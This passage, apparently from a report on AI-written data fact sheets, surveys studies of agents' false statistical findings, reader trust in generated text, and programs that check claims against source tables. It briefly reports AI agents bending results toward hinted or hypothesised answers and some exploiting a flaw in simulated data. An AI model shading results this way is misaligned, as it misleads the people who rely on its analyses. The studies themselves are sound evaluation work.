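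Liu then added a sentence to the instructions telling three of the agents to report success only if they could reject chance at the 5 percent level, taking into account everything they had tried. The table shows how often they reported success with and without this rule. In the datasets with a weak pattern, one predictor explained 1 percent of the variation in returns.

| | No pattern, without rule | No pattern, with rule | Weak pattern, without rule | Weak pattern, with rule |
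|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The rule almost eliminated false findings, but Sol and Terra also missed most of the real patterns. The standard test detected the weak pattern in 56 percent of datasets. For a fact sheet, missing a weak pattern usually does less harm than publishing a false one, so the rule may be worth using there.

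A hint about the expected answer also changed the results. In a separate experiment on different simulated data, Liu told the agents either that earlier research pointed to a real pattern or that success was very unlikely. Terra reported success in 87 percent of datasets after the optimistic hint and 34 percent after the skeptical one, and the other two agents shifted the same way. A few of Terra's models exploited a flaw in the simulated data, but the gap remained large after Liu accounted for this. A user who asks for "the growth story in these figures" gives a similar hint, although the experiment did not test fact sheets.

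Selection can also happen after the calculations. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports a test in which two agents had to choose, among defensible analyses, the result that best fitted a hypothesis. The estimates changed little. The share that was clearly negative rose from 18.7 to 26.0 percent for one agent and from 23.4 to 24.7 percent for the other, both changes within the margin of error. But one agent's verdicts shifted toward the hypothesis, which a reviewer who recomputed only the estimates would not have noticed.

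### Choosing the wrong test

Even a single test can support a misleading statement if it doesn't suit the data. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cancer research. The question was whether tumors with more mutations differ in purity, the share of cancer cells in a sample. A few extreme values made the connection look highly significant in a linear regression, which fits a straight line to the data. A rank-based test, which uses only the order of the values and so limits the effect of extremes, found no significant connection.

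GPT-5.4 noticed the extreme values but used linear regression anyway and reported a connection. Running the same regression again would confirm the p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong), but the conclusion depends on a handful of tumors.

Miao and colleagues built P-Bench to measure how often this happens. It contains 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. An agent receives a question and a dataset, chooses a test, runs it, and reports a p-value and a decision. The hidden answer comes from rerunning the analysis in the original publication or course material. The hard tasks require specialized methods or contain deliberately flawed data.

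The next table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded. The stricter standard requires the right decision and a p-value close to the reference.

| | Easy, right decision | Easy, stricter standard | Hard, right decision | Hard, stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
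| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

With only two possible decisions, 58 percent on the hard tasks is not much better than the 50 percent that guessing would get if the answers were evenly split. The stricter scores probably overstate the problem, because researchers can often defend more than one test, and a sound alternative may give a different p-value. Models released since GPT-5.4 (March 2026) may also do better.

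The researchers built their own agent, Fisher-R1, by training Qwen2.5-Coder on simulated datasets with known answers, rewarding it mainly for getting close to the correct p-value. The training clearly helped, but much of the improvement came from finishing more analyses. With the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, operational failures fell from 185 to 36 of the 425 tasks, while wrong choices of method fell only from 50 to 29. On tasks with deliberately flawed data, the smaller Fisher-R1 still met the stricter standard only 23.1 percent of the time.

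P-Bench tests agents on one hypothesis at a time, so a good score doesn't show that an agent can search a table for patterns without reporting false ones. An agent could choose the right test for each of 20 patterns and still have a 64 percent chance of reporting at least one false finding if the data were pure noise.

### The fact sheet on closed companies

FactFlow's fact sheet on failed Chinese startups is a harder case, because neither a better test nor a different time period would fix it. The table lists 1,234 companies that closed between 2010 and 2019, with their industry, location, funding, survival time and cause of failure. According to Vu and colleagues, the sheet calls Beijing a "major innovation hub" because it has the most startups in the table, 519.

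The count may be perfectly correct, and Beijing really is a center for new companies. The problem is that a count of closed companies doesn't show this. A city can have many closures because it has many startups or because its startups fail unusually often:

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{companies that closed}}{\text{companies that existed}}$$

The table lists 519 startups in Beijing that closed and none that survived, so it can't show the failure rate. The rate would be 10 percent if there had been 5,190 startups in total, and 86.5 percent if there had been 600.

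Recomputing the count would only confirm the 519, and testing variations of the claim might not reveal the problem. If Beijing led in every year and every industry, the claim would look robust, but every variation would still count only failures. To catch this, a checker has to ask what a row in the table represents.

Other statements on the sheet have the same weakness. It reports a peak in startups in 2017, but Vu and colleagues list the year each company closed, so this is probably a peak in closures. It also reports that education companies survived longest on average, but this average covers only companies that failed. An industry in which almost every company survives could still have a short average if its few failures closed early.

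FactFlow had enough information to avoid the mistake, because the user's request to "analyze the reasons for startup failures" made clear that the companies had failed. The sheet's three sections cover industries, trends and funding, and geography. None is about the reasons for failure, even though the table has a column for them.

An accurate sentence much less likely to mislead would be: "Of the 1,234 closed companies in this table, 519 (42 percent) were in Beijing. The table does not show how many Beijing companies survived."

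## Why readers accept misleading statements

A careful reader could notice what is wrong with FactFlow's claim that Beijing is a "major innovation hub". There is an argument that most readers won't:

1. Readers seldom see the source table, and seldom consult it when they can.
2. Fluent, precise or well-designed text raises their trust.
3. Their trust depends little on whether the text is accurate.
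4. So errors in the text become beliefs.

Trust is a reader's willingness to rely on a text or its source, while a belief is something the reader takes to be true of the data. The argument depends on trust leading to belief, but a reader can rate a summary as trustworthy and remember nothing from it.

### How often people check

People use a fact sheet to avoid reading the table behind it, so probably few of them open the table. Better evidence comes from people who had the data at hand. For *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), Lee, Ward and colleagues recruited 20 people aged 18 to 30 who had no training in data analysis or design and no experience with tools such as Excel. Each received a file of data on movies or cars and three tasks, such as showing a film investor which genres perform better. They worked with ChatGPT for as long as they liked and wrote down three to five insights per task. The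 60 sessions produced 178 charts.

Three researchers with experience in chart design judged 22 of the charts unusable, meaning nobody could interpret them, and another 20 less usable. ChatGPT didn't flag any of these 42 charts as faulty. It didn't mention the problem in 12 cases, and in the other 30 it suggested an improvement but presented it as optional.

The participants didn't make up for this. Lee and colleagues recorded only three attempts to verify data. Most asked ChatGPT for its equations or how it had combined the numbers, so they relied on the system that had made the chart. By comparison, participants tried 16 times to remove visual clutter. They evidently worked on problems they could see, and a tidy chart doesn't show that a total is wrong. The verification count comes from the participants' prompts, so it would miss anyone who opened the file to check the data themselves.

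Some problems could not be seen in a single chart, which would have seemed fine on its own. For example, two participants received almost identical line charts of movie budgets and earnings, but the trends were opposite because ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures for one participant and added them up for the other.

### What makes a text seem trustworthy

The same participants rated their confidence in ChatGPT's output at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.93. In interviews, seven said they trusted it partly because it could follow instructions, and eight mentioned how clear the charts looked. One participant called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", although the charts from that person's sessions had 2.4 design flaws on average.

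Neither reason has much to do with accuracy. A system can do exactly what the user asked and still use the wrong rows. Someone who reads a finished fact sheet gave no instructions, so their only remaining reason to accept it is that it seems clear.

Lee and colleagues relied on participants' own reports for the link between clear presentation and trust, and didn't compare polished and unpolished versions of the same content. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) came closer to that comparison in *LLM or Human?*. They took 150 machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT's release and prepared three versions of each abstract: the original, one that the small model Llama 3.1 8B edited, and one that it wrote from the full paper. Sixty-nine readers with relevant expertise rated abstracts for trust and quality, then saw all three versions and picked a favorite. Only half the readers knew which version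 was which.

The others did barely better than chance, identifying the source correctly in 35 of 98 cases, or 36 percent, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. They took 20 of the 33 machine-written abstracts for purely human work, and one reader praised one of them as the work of "a well educated researcher".

Readers who didn't know the source had no significant preference for any version, and their trust ratings were close to neutral for all three. Among those who did know, 55 percent chose the edited version. Editing by a model therefore didn't raise trust by itself, which counts against the idea that fluency alone persuades readers. The test is weak, though, because all three versions were competent academic prose, and a comparison with stilted template sentences might well turn out differently. None of these studies varied precision alone, for example by comparing "5.7 percent"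 with "about 6 percent".

### Whether readers can tell right from wrong

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured how often readers accept true and false statements. Readers would accept true statements much more often if their trust depended on accuracy. The participants were high school graduates, and each judged eight answers from a language model to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Most could follow an explanation but not solve the problem. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

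Five groups of 25 people took part. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the intermediate text it writes before answering, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The last two groups saw explanations written afterward, which gave one group reasons only for the answer and the other reasons both for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust |
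|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

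Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their data only partly support this. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, which the researchers attribute to limited knowledge of the subject matter. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by almost 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 4. Each percentage in their table comes from about 100 judgments, so a 4-point difference could easily be chance.

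The more robust result is that everyone did badly. Participants judged between 54 and 60 percent of the answers correctly, when random guessing would have given 50. They had a financial incentive to be careful, but they couldn't check the answers.

People didn't judge answers more accurately when they found a reasoning trace helpful, either. They accepted 87 percent of those answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they didn't find the trace helpful, they accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly. Some may have called a trace helpful because they already agreed with the answer. Knowledge made a much bigger difference. With no explanation, people who said they knew the solution judged 80 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 47 percent for people who said they couldn't solve the problem.

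Half of the answers in this experiment were wrong, which is far more than in most generated text. Suppose a share e of statements is false, and readers accept a share R of the true ones and F of the false ones. Then

$$\text{false share of accepted statements} = \frac{eF}{eF + (1-e)R}$$

If one statement in 20 is false (e = 0.05) and the rates are those for one-sided arguments (R = 0.74, F = 0.58), 4.0 percent of the reader's beliefs will be false. A reader who believed everything would have 5 percent false beliefs, so the reader's judgment reduces the share by only a fifth. The rates might change when errors are rarer, but probably not in the reader's favor, because people who rarely meet errors have less reason to look for them.

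In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested statements about data rather than exam problems. Ninety people whose jobs involved data analysis rated ten statements about visitors to an online shop, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four were false. One was that the shop had over 2,000 times as many visits from the United States as from Colombia, when the correct figure was 1,844 times. Another was that email accounted for 45 percent of visits by people aged 45 to 70, which was the figure for all ages.

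The 30 people who saw no evidence rated the false statements 1.63 on average and the true ones 1.11. The two sets covered different facts, so this gap doesn't mean that people prefer false statements. Without the data, nobody could have spotted the errors, and people mildly believed what they read.

Another 30 participants saw the Python code and its output beside the statements. They rated true statements 2.40 on average and false ones 0.03, so the evidence helped a good deal, even though more than half of them had little or no coding experience. But they were still undecided about the false statements, and they rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 1.80 although four of its ten statements were false. The last group saw a display of the calculation that marked each mismatch in red, and their rating of false statements fell to −2.17. Because the system had already found the errors, this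 result shows that readers accept corrections, but not that they can find mistakes themselves.

### How titles change what readers conclude

Readers can also draw different conclusions from the same correct data. In *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics*, Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2018) showed 104 Americans two charts, each with data that supported both sides of a political question. In one chart, the United States had accepted the third-highest number of Syrian refugees among the countries shown, but the lowest number relative to its population. Some people saw a title saying the United States had taken more refugees than Britain, Italy, Russia and Finland combined. Others saw one saying it had taken a lower percentage than Britain, Spain, Finland and Australia. Both titles fit the data, just as "visits rose by 5.7 percent" fits the museum table.

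Participants studied each chart for at least 30 seconds and answered factual questions about it. Later, with the chart out of sight, they wrote its main message. Of the 198 messages, 97 were neutral and 101 favored one side. Of those 101, 77 matched the slant of the title the participant had seen.

About 80 percent of the participants called the information neutral, and 44 of the 104 explained that it was simply statistics, which suggests that numbers can make a selective statement seem impartial. A third of the participants couldn't remember either title, although many of them had already given the content of one as the main message.

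However, the title people saw did not significantly affect whether they changed their minds about admitting refugees or raising the defense budget. A short experiment is unlikely to shift opinions of that kind, but a title may have more influence on opinions about museum visits, because most people don't hold firm ones.

Seeing the data didn't protect people either. *Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment* (Kong, Liu and Karahalios, 2019) describes a follow-up in which 200 participants saw charts with the part described by the title either dimmed or removed. In both versions, people's recall matched the title more often than the chart. More people noticed bias when that part was removed, but most still considered the chart neutral.

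Other work suggests that the chart itself plays a larger role. *Striking a Balance* (2022) describes an experiment in which the text drew attention to a minor feature of a chart, but readers usually took away a more prominent one. Lim, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Title Framing Influence Pattern Identification in Line Charts?*, found signs that both the title and the chart's shape influence readers. They gave 42 people up to 15 seconds for each of 50 charts from the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and asked which pattern they saw. For nine of the ten charts with titles of more than ten words, a majority chose the intended pattern. But a majority also chose it for seven charts that had a striking shape and only a short or neutral title. The charts kept their published titles, so editors may have written longer titles for clearer patterns.

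For the museums, this suggests that the chart's starting year affects whether readers are misled. A line that starts in 2022 shows an obvious drop, which may keep readers from taking the title "Visits rose by 5.7 percent" as a full description of the trend. A chart that starts in 2023 shows only the rise, so it misleads readers in the same way as the title.

Wording may also affect people's opinion of the writer more than their expectations about the data. In *The Role of Text in Visualizations* (2024), text on a chart had a small effect on how people predicted a trend would continue, but a large effect on how biased they thought the chart's author was.

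### Suspicious readers

Some readers do not trust generated text. Akpinar and colleagues classed 26 percent of their readers as "Pragmatic Skeptics", who doubted that language models are suited to complex work. They also cite 13 experiments by other researchers in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. But in their own study, readers' trust was higher when they knew the source, even for abstracts that the model had written alone. University of Vienna guidelines on climate charts draw on interviews in which some people found sensational titles emotionally manipulative.

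Suspicion protects readers only if they direct it at the right statements, since someone who doubts everything will reject true statements along with false ones. In the abstract study, readers who didn't know the source suspected that a language model had been involved in all three versions, including the originals, which were written before ChatGPT.

Readers who doubt a model's output don't reliably check it, either. In Lee and colleagues' study, eight of the 20 participants voiced skepticism about ChatGPT, and one said it can "always get small things wrong, or pretty big things wrong". Only two of the eight tried to verify any data.

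People may well check more when a mistake would have consequences for them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had no personal stake in the movies or cars. A manager about to present figures to a board might behave differently, but none of these experiments compared high stakes with low ones. The exam study, which offered small payments, suggests that motivation isn't enough when people have no way to check.

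### Belief and trust in these studies

Some of these studies cannot show whether readers believed the errors, because they only asked people how much they trusted or liked what they saw.

| Study | What people reported | Belief or trust |
|---|---|---|
| Law and colleagues | How accurate each statement about the data seemed, and how reliable the chatbot was | Both |
| Palod and colleagues | Whether each exam answer was correct, and how much they trusted it | Both |
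| Kong and colleagues, 2018 and 2019 | The chart's main message, and whether the information was neutral | Both |
| Lim and colleagues | The pattern they saw in a chart | Belief |
| Lee and colleagues | Insights from the data, and confidence in ChatGPT | Both |
| Akpinar and colleagues | Ratings of trust and quality, and a preferred version | Trust only |

High trust and very little checking led to fairly few false beliefs in Lee and colleagues' study, which used simple datasets. Participants wrote down three to five insights in each of 60 sessions, and only 11 insights, about 4 to 6 percent, were factually wrong. Ten of the 11 came from misreading charts with design problems, and participants hadn't copied any of them from ChatGPT's text. The count leaves out insights that were true but misleading.

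None of these studies gave people a generated fact sheet and then tested what they believed about the data. Vu and colleagues' participants read generated fact sheets but only rated them. An experiment to test this would be easy to run. One group could read a museum fact sheet that reports only the rise in visits since 2023, and another a version that adds the fall since 2022. Both groups would then say, without looking at the sheet, whether the museums had more visits in 2024 than in 2022.

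## Checking statements by recomputing them

Readers seldom compare a fact sheet with its source table, but a program can do so before publication. An executable check is a query or program that recomputes one statement from the table and returns true or false.

The arithmetic in such a check is reliable because a database or a Python interpreter does it. The hard part is translating the English sentence into a query with the same meaning, which is usually done by a language model. If the translation is wrong, the result doesn't show whether the sentence is true, even if the query runs perfectly.

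### From a sentence to a verdict

Take the sentence "Visits fell in 2023 and partly recovered in 2024, when Harbour took almost half of them." Checking it takes four steps:

1. Split the sentence into statements. This one has three, and in the last one "them" has to become "visits to the four museums in 2024".
2. Translate each statement into a query. "Partly recovered" becomes a test of whether the 2024 total lies between the totals for 2023 and 2022.
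3. Run the queries on the source table. The totals are 750, 583 and 616, and Harbour's share in 2024 is 300/616, or 0.487.
4. Compare the results with the wording. The first two statements pass. The third passes only if somebody has decided that 48.7 percent counts as "almost half".

Now suppose a summary contains the statement "Most museums grew in 2024." S is now the set of museums with more visits in 2024 than in 2023, and "most" again requires more than half of R, the four museums, to be in S. If the table has one column per year, the query could be:

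```
SELECT COUNT(*) AS museums,
       SUM(CASE WHEN visits_2024 > visits_2023
           THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) AS grew
FROM museums;
```

It returns 4 for "museums" and 1 for "grew", because only Harbour gained visitors. One is not more than half of four, so the check returns false.

Other quantifiers use the same two sets with a different final comparison. Eida and colleagues give these conditions:

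| Statement | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "All museums grew in 2024." | $R \subseteq S$ | False |
| "Some museums grew in 2024." | $R \cap S \neq \emptyset$ | True |
| "No museum grew in 2024." | $R \cap S = \emptyset$ | False |

The condition for "all" is also met when R is empty. "All museums with more than 500,000 visits grew in 2024" is true of the museum table because there are no such museums, and so no exceptions. A sensible checker therefore also tests whether R is empty.

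Numbers need a rounding rule. Jo, Trummer and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets*, count a claimed number e as correct if some rounding ρ of the query's result produces it:

$$\rho(q(D)) = e$$

Here q is the query and D is the data, and the result may be rounded to any number of significant digits. Total visits rose by 5.66 percent in 2024, so "5.7 percent" and "6 percent" both pass, while "5.5 percent" fails. But the totals for 2023 and 2024 (583,000 and 616,000) both round to 600,000, so "The museums had 600,000 visits in 2023 and 600,000 in 2024" would also pass and hide the rise. A stricter rule could forbid rounding that makes two different numbers in a comparison look equal.

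### Guessing the query: AggChecker

Jo and colleagues built AggChecker before language models could write reliable queries. It worked like a spell checker. An author uploaded a draft and its dataset, and the program colored the claims that seemed wrong so the author could correct them before publication.

Translation was difficult because writers rarely use the same words as their data. In one test article, from the news site FiveThirtyEight, a sentence about American football players mentions "lifetime bans", which the dataset records as "indef" in a column called "games". AggChecker therefore didn't settle on one translation. It combined functions, columns and filters into many candidate queries, often tens of thousands per article, and estimated how likely each was to be the one the writer meant:

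$$P(Q \mid S, E) \propto P(S \mid Q) \cdot P(E \mid Q) \cdot P(Q)$$

Q is a candidate query, S is how well its parts match the keywords around the claim, and E is whether its result matches the number in the text. P(Q) is the query's prior probability, estimated from the rest of the article. For example, if the queries for most of the other claims filter by the length of a ban, the query for this one probably does too.

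The football article also says that one of the lifetime bans was for gambling. A query that counted every gambling suspension fitted the keywords slightly better, but it returned 5. A query that counted only indefinite suspensions for gambling returned 1, which matches the article, and got the higher final probability (0.197 against 0.059).

This method assumes that most claims are true. AggChecker set the probability that a claim is true at 0.999, so a matching result made a candidate query 999 times as likely as a mismatch did. The assumption helps the program translate true claims into queries, but it can also make the program miss false ones. Suppose a draft discusses the Abbey's figures for 2023 and then says "The Abbey had 190,000 visits in 2024." The correct query returns 180, while the query for 2023 returns 190. The match could lead the program to choose the wrong year and mark the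 statement as correct.

Jo and colleagues tested AggChecker on 392 claims from 53 published articles and summaries written by people, some for major newspapers. Twelve percent of the claims were wrong, and 17 of the texts had at least one error. Working alone, the program flagged about 34 of the 48 wrong claims (70.8 percent), but it also flagged some 60 correct ones, so only 36.2 percent of its flags were justified.

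AggChecker did much better when a person could choose among its suggested queries. Eight participants, nearly all computer science students, checked claims six times as fast with AggChecker as by writing their own queries. They also found every error with it, compared with 30 percent when they wrote their own queries, although the six articles contained only three errors. In a separate test, untrained online workers who used AggChecker found 56 percent of the errors in an article, while those who used a spreadsheet found none.

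One sentence in the football article says that three lifetime bans were for repeated drug offenses, but the data contain four. The author explained that the site had updated the data several weeks after publication without changing the sentence. A publisher who keeps the query for each statement can rerun every query whenever the table changes.

### Showing the evidence: Aletheia

By 2024, a language model could do the translation. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Says Otherwise*, describe a prototype called Aletheia that sends each text through seven prompts. The first five find the sentences that make claims about data, split compound claims, and fill in pronouns and missing context such as the year. The sixth assigns each statement to one of ten fact types, and the seventh fills in a form for that type. For "Harbour took 49 percent of all visits in 2024", the form would look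 roughly like this:

```
{"measure": "visits", "value": "49%",
 "focus": [{"museum": "Harbour"}],
 "subspace": [{"year": 2024}]}
```

The "subspace" defines the whole, and the "focus" defines the part. Ordinary code, rather than the model, then decides whether the statement is true by computing 300/616 and comparing the result with the claimed value.

The researchers tested the last two prompts on 400 claims, which they generated from templates and had a model reword. GPT-4 assigned every claim to the right type and filled in 89.5 percent of the forms without a mistake. For proportions, it filled in only 45 percent correctly, mainly because it had to find every filter and decide whether each one belonged to the part or the whole. Swapping the two filters in the Harbour example would give the share of Harbour's visits that took place in 2024. That is 300 out of 950, or 32 percent, so the program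 would reject a true statement. Newer models should make this mistake less often, but real prose is messier than reworded templates.

Aletheia shows users the relevant data as a table or chart, along with the filters it applied. In the paper's example, a sports editor checks a player's rank "among all centers" and notices that the program ranked him among players in every position. The editor adds the missing filter and gets a new verdict.

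Twenty people with graduate training tested the two ways of showing evidence, charts and tables. They judged about 90 percent of the claims correctly with either one, but took an average of 7.9 seconds with charts and 15.0 seconds with tables. They were always right about ranks and proportions, but only about two-thirds of the time about outliers, which statisticians define in different ways. Nineteen of the 20 said that seeing the filters made them more confident that the system had retrieved the right data. That confidence is useful only if the filters are right, and the study didn't measure how often people notice a wrong one.

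### A test on 100 generated tables

Unlike those two tests, Eida and colleagues used statements that language models had derived from tables by themselves, in a task they call STAT-TO-TEXT. They had GPT-5.5 invent 100 tables on subjects such as health care, farming and sports, each with 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns. Four freely available models, two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, then wrote 20 statements about each table, using words such as "all", "most" and "no".

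Each model then wrote a Python program to check its own statements, with one function per statement. It received the statements and the column headers but not the values in the cells, so it had to code each statement's general meaning and couldn't fit the code to particular numbers. One statement about a table of patients was "Most patients older than 60 have cholesterol above 200 mg/dL." Six patients were over 60, and exactly half of them had cholesterol above 200, so the check correctly returned false.

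The table shows how many of the 100 tables completed the process, and what share of the statements about them were grounded (used only what appears in the table they describe) and accurate (passed the check).

| Model | Tables completed | Grounded | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 100% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 99.9% | 71.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78 | 96.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 95 | 99.5% | 93.8% |

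All of the smallest model's statements were grounded, but fewer than half passed when recomputed. The largest model's statements were almost as well grounded and far more accurate.

Because a model's checking code can also be wrong, people judged the statements about 30 tables per model, or 600 statements for each. They agreed with the programs 91.2 percent of the time overall. The published percentages also make it possible to work out the two kinds of mistake separately:

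| Model | Agreement with people | False statements caught | True statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 230 of 262 | 90 of 338 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.7% | 144 of 148 | 46 of 452 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96.0% | 44 of 46 | 22 of 554 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 97.5% | 20 of 21 | 14 of 579 |

Together, the programs caught 438 of the 477 false statements. Only 39 of the 1,790 statements that passed were false, about 2 percent. A rejection was much weaker evidence, since 172 of the 610 rejected statements were true. With GPT-OSS 120B, 14 of 34 rejections were mistaken. An editor should therefore check a rejected statement before deciding whether to delete it.

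These results are about as good as one could hope for from models of this size, but the conditions were favorable because the tables were small and clean and the prompt called for statements that could be checked against the data. A vague statement such as "Visits recovered strongly" would have been much harder to translate into a computation.

### What changes with large tables

The query that checks "Most museums grew in 2024" is the same length whether the table lists four museums or four million. But there are many more ways to pick the wrong rows from a large table or a collection of tables.

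*Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) describes a system of language-model agents that explores databases by itself, writes queries and reports the exact SQL behind each verdict. The system reached 94.3 percent accuracy on TabFact, a standard set of claims about Wikipedia tables. Those tables are small, though, and results on official statistics look very different.

*Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (Devasier, Putta and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for automatic fact-checking built from 434 statistical tables published by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The tables average 596,552 rows. A program selected notable facts, such as a country's rank or a long decline, and a language model put them into words. The researchers made false versions by changing a number, a rank, a period or a direction.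 The final set has 78,503 claims in four languages.

The researchers' own checking system splits a claim into parts, searches for the best table for each part and has a model write an SQL query. The system gives the model only the column names and a selection of values, not the whole table. A model then uses the query result to label the claim true, false or "not enough information". On 317 claims that people had reviewed, the system was right 15.5 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 36.0 percent when the researchers gave it the correct table, and to 42.7 percent when they also removed claims that reviewers had found faulty.

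Those scores are lower than random guessing between true and false would achieve, mainly because the system so often answered "not enough information" (53 percent of its answers on the full test set). It found the right table 32.2 percent of the time and the right data within it only 18.3 percent of the time. A table on road safety, for example, may contain both crashes with injuries and deaths, and a query has to select the correct one. An editor has to spend time on an unresolved claim, but it is less harmful than a false claim that passes the check.

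The source table of a fact sheet is normally known, so the 36.0 percent figure is more relevant here than the 15.5 percent. The model was also fairly small, and a current one would probably write better queries. Still, the contrast with STAT-TO-TEXT suggests that a checker that works on 15 rows may not work on half a million. Developers can also test their checkers on *ClaimDB* (2026), a similar test with 53,368 claims about 80 real databases.

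#### Reasoning over the table without running code

Some systems have a model read the table and do the calculation in words. In *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng, 2026), a Planner lists the steps, an Executor carries them out, and a Verifier reviews the result and can send it back.

One of their claims is that reused water made up 55.82 percent of a mining company's operational water use over seven years. The Executor adds up both rows and divides:

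$$\frac{1{,}099{,}107}{1{,}968{,}929} = 0.5582$$

The table also has a section for mining operations alone, which lists the same amounts of reused water but lower total use. Using that section would give 74.8 percent, so choosing the right rows matters as much here as in a query.

The paper prints this calculation twice, once with 1,999,107 as the numerator. That would give 101.5 percent, yet the line still ends in 55.82. This may be only a typing error, but it shows that a written calculation can end in a result that doesn't follow from the line before it, whereas a program computes the result from the numbers it divides.

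With the largest model, the system scored 0.71 on one set of claims about scientific tables and 0.90 on another, where 1 is perfect. These scores are respectable, but the method needs the relevant data to fit in the model's input. Even at ten tokens per row, an average OECD table would be about six million tokens. Saha and colleagues leave tables that don't fit for future work. The three roles also made checking slow. With one small model, they increased the time to check 300 claims from 4 minutes to 110.

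In a hybrid approach, the model specifies what to check and other software decides how to check it. *Evergreen* (2026) describes a system that uses this approach to check summaries that language models write from large collections of data. The system scored 0.94 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, and its optimizations cut the cost by about two-thirds.

### When the check itself is wrong

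#### Wrong translation

The checkers in STAT-TO-TEXT made some elementary logical mistakes, most of them in code written by the smallest model. One statement was that most employees had a performance rating of at least 4.0. Only one employee had a lower rating, but the program returned false, as if the statement had been about all employees. The same mistake would reject the true statement "Most of the museums lost visitors in 2024" because Harbour did not.

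Another program searched for a corn farm that used less than 645 kilograms of fertilizer. It found one that used 611 kilograms, which proves the statement, but listed it as a violation. In at least eight cases, a program reported no violations but still returned false.

A developer can catch many such errors by testing the check on altered data. For "Most of the museums lost visitors in 2024", the developer could change the table so that only the Abbey lost visitors and see whether the result switches from true to false. A check that returns the same result for both tables isn't testing the statement.

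#### Ambiguous wording

Some statements can be correctly translated into more than one calculation. For example, "The average museum had more visits in 2024" can be true of the mean but false of the median, and a checker that uses the mean without reporting that choice will then approve it.

Saha and colleagues found several disputes of this kind. One claim was that a method "outperforms" two others, although it tied with one of them on some measures. A strict verifier rejected the claim, while a more lenient model accepted it because the method was better overall. Another claim put a loan facility at $750 million, when the figure in the company report was $729.2 million. The strict verifier rejected it because of the 2.8 percent difference, which Saha and colleagues consider too severe. But the strict verifier is right under the rounding rule of Jo and colleagues, because 729.2 rounds to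 729, 730 or 700, not 750.

Devasier and colleagues ran into the same problem when they had two models verify their generated claims. One model, Llama 3.3, kept rejecting rounded numbers until the researchers changed its instructions. A publisher should settle such rules before running any checks. If a sentence still has two reasonable translations with different results, it is best to rewrite it, for example as "The median museum had fewer visits in 2024", which leaves the checker much less to decide.

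#### Statements that never get a verdict

None of the four models in STAT-TO-TEXT completed all 100 tables. Some, including GPT-OSS 20B, used up their available tokens on reasoning. GPT-OSS 20B lost nine tables this way before it had written any statements. It lost another 13 by the end of the checking stage, which left 78.

The accuracy scores cover only the completed tables. For GPT-OSS 20B, 87.3 percent of the statements about 78 tables passed, so only about 68 percent of the statements the researchers asked for were produced and passed. Harder tables may also be more likely to break the code, which would make the published accuracy too high. In a newsroom, a crashed program shouldn't count as a pass, and the statement still needs a repaired check or a person to review it.

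#### The same mistake in the text and the check

A check is most useful when its errors are independent of the writer's. In STAT-TO-TEXT, the same model wrote the statement and the program that tested it, which Eida and colleagues list as a limitation. If a model leaves out the 2022 data when it writes "Visits have risen since 2022", it may leave them out again when it writes the check, which then returns true.

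Saha and colleagues' results suggest that a second model can help if the first is weak. When Mistral-7B played all three roles, it scored 0.23 on the harder set of scientific claims, below the 0.49 it reached by reasoning alone. With GPT-20B as Verifier, the score rose to 0.58, though part of the gain probably came from GPT-20B being a better model. For the largest model, Qwen-235B, using another model as Verifier made no difference on those claims and lowered accuracy on financial documents.

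A second model doesn't help if both rely on the same faulty definition. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes a business-data agent with two rounds of checks, one before and one after a query runs. Both rounds use the same file of definitions, so both can miss an error in it. The checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed in one test were wrong, as were 8 of 24 in another.

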